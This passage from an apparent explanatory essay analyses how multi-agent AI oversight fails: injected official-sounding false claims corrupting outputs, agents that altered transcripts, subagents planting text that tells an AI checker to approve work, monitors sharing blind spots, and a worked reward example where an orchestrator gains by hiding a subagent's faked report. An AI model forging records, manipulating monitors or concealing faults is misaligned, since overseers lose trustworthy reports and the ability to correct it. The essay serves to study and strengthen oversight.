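| Claim checker, all unknown claims verified | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
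| Guard that replaces whole messages it judges unsafe | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |

The guard in the last row prevented most infections but also stopped most of the work. A supervisor who counted only infections would have rated it much too highly.

Detecting false claims did little good unless the safeguard also acted on them. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues let the safeguard look for false claims but not block them or send them back. Only 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no safeguard, and this version used more tokens than any other in the test. An orchestrator that notices a doubtful figure but still passes it on fails in much the same way.

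The claim checker is itself a central component. If it confirms a false claim, it will return true claims that contradict it, and every agent will receive the false version with the checker's approval. How often that happens depends on the model doing the comparison. On a small set of claims labelled by people, GPT-4o-mini accepted 20.5% of unsupported claims as supported, while a much smaller specialised model accepted 2.3%. (The percentages fit 9 and 1 out of 44.)

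### False records

Even a central monitor that reasons perfectly can reach the wrong verdict if its records are false. The agents in the METR and Redwood investigation altered their transcripts for a scorer that never read them. A central monitor does read such records, so one successful forgery could mislead it about every agent whose work depends on the forged record.

A false message usually does more damage when it sounds official. Xie and colleagues inserted one false claim into each task, either plainly or in official-sounding language, such as "per company policy". The plain version corrupted the final result in at most 12% of runs, apart from one combination of framework and task where it reached 47%. The official-sounding version corrupted 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. LangGraph also has a hub and reached 100%, so a central supervisor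 does not prevent this by itself.

Self-review hardly helped against such wording. When agents in LangGraph reviewed their own messages, fewer than 1% of results stayed free of the claim. The claim agrees with everything the agent has been told, so rereading the message gives it no reason to object.

A subagent could also write text meant to manipulate the monitor. Tomašev and colleagues list several ways a malicious agent could do this, including false progress reports and text in the finished work that instructs an AI checker to approve it. A monitor that reads whole trajectories is more exposed to such text than one that runs a test and looks only at the result.

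If an agent has falsified one record, its other records may be false too, so an AI monitor needs evidence that the agent can't edit. In the same way, an inspector who finds that an electrician's certificate is false should measure the circuit rather than rely on the electrician's diary. The plan helps by identifying what the monitor should check, provided that the suspected agent can't edit the plan either.

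### Monitors with the same blind spots

A second monitor can catch faults that the first misses, but it helps less if both tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults. If the second misses 60% of the faults that got past the first, both miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, three times as many.

A less accurate second monitor could then be the better choice, because its overall accuracy matters less than how many of the first monitor's missed faults it catches. If it misses 40% of all faults, independently of the first, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of faults.

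There is evidence that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Including correct answers would make any two accurate models look alike, because both are usually right. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, models with the same base architecture, and models that were individually accurate.

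The result for accurate models is the most troubling for oversight. A developer who replaces a weak monitor with a better one might find that it misses fewer faults, but that more of its misses coincide with those of the agents it checks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) states the same conclusion in its title. It pairs judge models with the models they judge, including 38 for Google's Gemma 2 27B.

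These correlations don't give us the 60% in the example, because they are measured only on questions that both models got wrong, while a supervisor needs to know how often the second monitor fails when the first has failed. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges, so two models may choose the same one without having learned it from a common source. Answering a multiple-choice question is also very different from reviewing a 100-step transcript.

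A developer can plant known faults in finished work to measure how often a second monitor catches what the first one misses. If the first monitor misses 100 of 500 planted faults, the developer gives those 100 to each candidate second monitor and picks the one that finds the most. The test covers only faults that somebody thought to plant, so it would not reveal a blind spot that the developer shares with both monitors.

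A different model from a different developer is a sensible starting point, though the evidence suggests that two highly accurate models may still fail on the same cases. A different type of check, such as a program that recalculates every total or a person who knows the business, may help more because it is less likely to share those failures. Tomašev and colleagues warn about a wider version of this problem, which they call cognitive monoculture. If most agents and monitors run on a few underlying models, those models become a single point of failure even when no single orchestrator is in charge.

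### When the supervisor gains from silence

In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who monitors the monitor of a team. They proposed making the monitor the residual claimant, who keeps whatever is left after everyone else is paid. If the team's output sells for $1,000 and wages come to $900, the monitor earns $100. A monitor who ignored a worker whose idleness costs the team $50 would lose half of that income.

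Most supervisors don't own what they supervise. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, usually cited by economists in its 1986 version), Tirole modelled a principal, a supervisor and an agent, and examined what happens when the supervisor and the agent can make a private deal. In his example, a worker makes parts and an engineer inspects a sample for faults. The principal can see that the parts arrived but not how good they are, so she relies on the engineer's report.

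If private deals are impossible, she can pay the engineer a flat wage, which gives him nothing to gain by lying, and use his honest reports to set the worker's pay. Apart from the cost of his wage, she does as well as if she had inspected the parts herself.

Private deals between the worker and the engineer undo this arrangement. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worker loses $100 if the engineer reports faults. The worker can offer the engineer a favour worth $50 to keep quiet, leaving both $50 better off. The principal could outbid the worker by paying the engineer more than $100 per report of faults, but then the engineer would have a reason to invent some. In Tirole's extreme case, where the principal sees only delivery, the engineer's reports become worthless and she would do better not to hire him.

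The favour can take forms other than money. A foreman who covers for his workers gets fewer complaints from them, and defence contractors have given jobs to officials they dealt with. Such deals are easier to sustain when people work together for a long time, because each can repay the other later. Tirole therefore expects organisations to rotate supervisors and bring in outside auditors, though he points out that a special police force to check the police doesn't fully solve the problem. He also expects them to rely on rigid rules, since a supervisor without discretion has little to offer in return for a favour.

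An agent can also pay the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to cover this case. The supervisor files no false report, so an auditor who compared reports with evidence would find nothing wrong.

A subagent often exists for a single assignment, so it and the orchestrator seldom work together for long. But they may not need an agreement to hide faults, because if training rewards the orchestrator for finishing tasks, both already benefit when a subagent's fault stays hidden.

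Suppose a subagent has faked one part of a report, and the orchestrator earns 1 point if the user accepts the report and nothing otherwise. If the orchestrator hides the fault, the user notices 20% of the time, so its expected score is 0.8. If it admits the fault and tries to repair it, the repair succeeds 70% of the time, so its expected score is 0.7. Training on these rewards therefore favours hiding. A penalty of more than 0.5 points when someone discovers a hidden fault would reverse this, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. Giving more than a third of a point for honestly reporting a failed repair would also reverse it.

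If the orchestrator received full credit for every honest report, much like the engineer on a flat wage, it would have no reason to hide faults but also no reason to finish the task. This is a strong argument against having one agent both complete the task and report its faults. A separate monitor that doesn't have to finish the task can receive its full reward for an accurate report, whatever the report contains.

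None of the experiments described so far shows an orchestrator learning to cover up for subagents in this way. The example shows only that a common way of scoring agents would reward it. Carelessness would produce many of the same records, including "all checks passed" for checks nobody ran.

Tirole also notes that organisations often have a supervisor divide a fixed reward among several agents, so that favouring one leaves less for the others. A developer could apply this idea by asking a monitor to pick the five most suspicious of 20 transcripts for a person to read. The monitor could then no longer approve everything, though it could still protect one bad subagent by ranking its transcript as less suspicious.

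### Separating the planner from the monitor

An orchestrator that plans the work, checks it and reports to the user can repeat the same misreading of the request at all three stages. A separate monitor can prevent this only if it has its own access to the evidence. If it receives the orchestrator's plan but not the user's request, it will confirm that the subagents followed the mistaken plan. The monitor should have the user's exact request, the current plan and the original records, and it should report directly to the principal.

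The extra monitor can also stop sound work by mistake. In the earlier example of ten subtasks and an orchestrator that ruins 5% of results, the task fails 14.1% of the time. A monitor that catches half of the orchestrator's own errors in time for repair lowers this to 11.8%. If it also wrongly stops more than about 2.6% of the sound results, total failures rise above 14.1% again. The monitor may still be worthwhile, because stopping sound work is usually less harmful than delivering a bad result. It is probably worth adding for changes to a payment system but not for renaming files.

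Tomašev and colleagues propose a more elaborate separation for networks in which agents from different owners hire one another. They write that one agent with a view of all the tasks can respond quickly when something goes wrong, but is a single point of failure and can become a bottleneck. Under their proposal, the two sides would therefore agree before the work starts on how to monitor it and whether a third party should do so. If the party delegating the task couldn't judge the result, an outside auditor or a panel could.

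Nobody at the top of a long chain can watch everyone below. If agent A hires B, and B hires C, B would check C's work and send A a signed report. A would check both the report and B's work, and a trusted third party would certify that B is competent to monitor others. This would make it clear who vouched for what. However, a signature proves only who sent a report, and if B shares C's blind spot, it will sign a false report even if it is honest. Certification also leaves open Alchian and Demsetz's question of who monitors the monitor, because someone would have to certify the third party.

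Another proposal is to have several agents judge a result and reward those that agree with the majority. This works when the truth is the easiest thing for them to agree on. If the judges run on similar models, they may share an error and agree on it just as easily, and a judge that noticed the error would lose its reward for reporting it.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose dividing a task until somebody can verify each piece. That makes individual mistakes easier to catch, but it brings back the problem of the joist, where each cut was safe on its own. They recognise this difficulty for malicious tasks, where the harmful purpose may appear only when someone combines the results. A supervisor therefore still needs to look at the whole, even after each piece has been verified.

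For accountability, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything below it or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. An AI agent has no money, so in practice a company would have to cover the liability under the first option. The second option helps only if the human has information beyond the orchestrator's own account. The framework is a proposal, and they report no experiments on whether it would catch a failing supervisor sooner than a simpler arrangement would.
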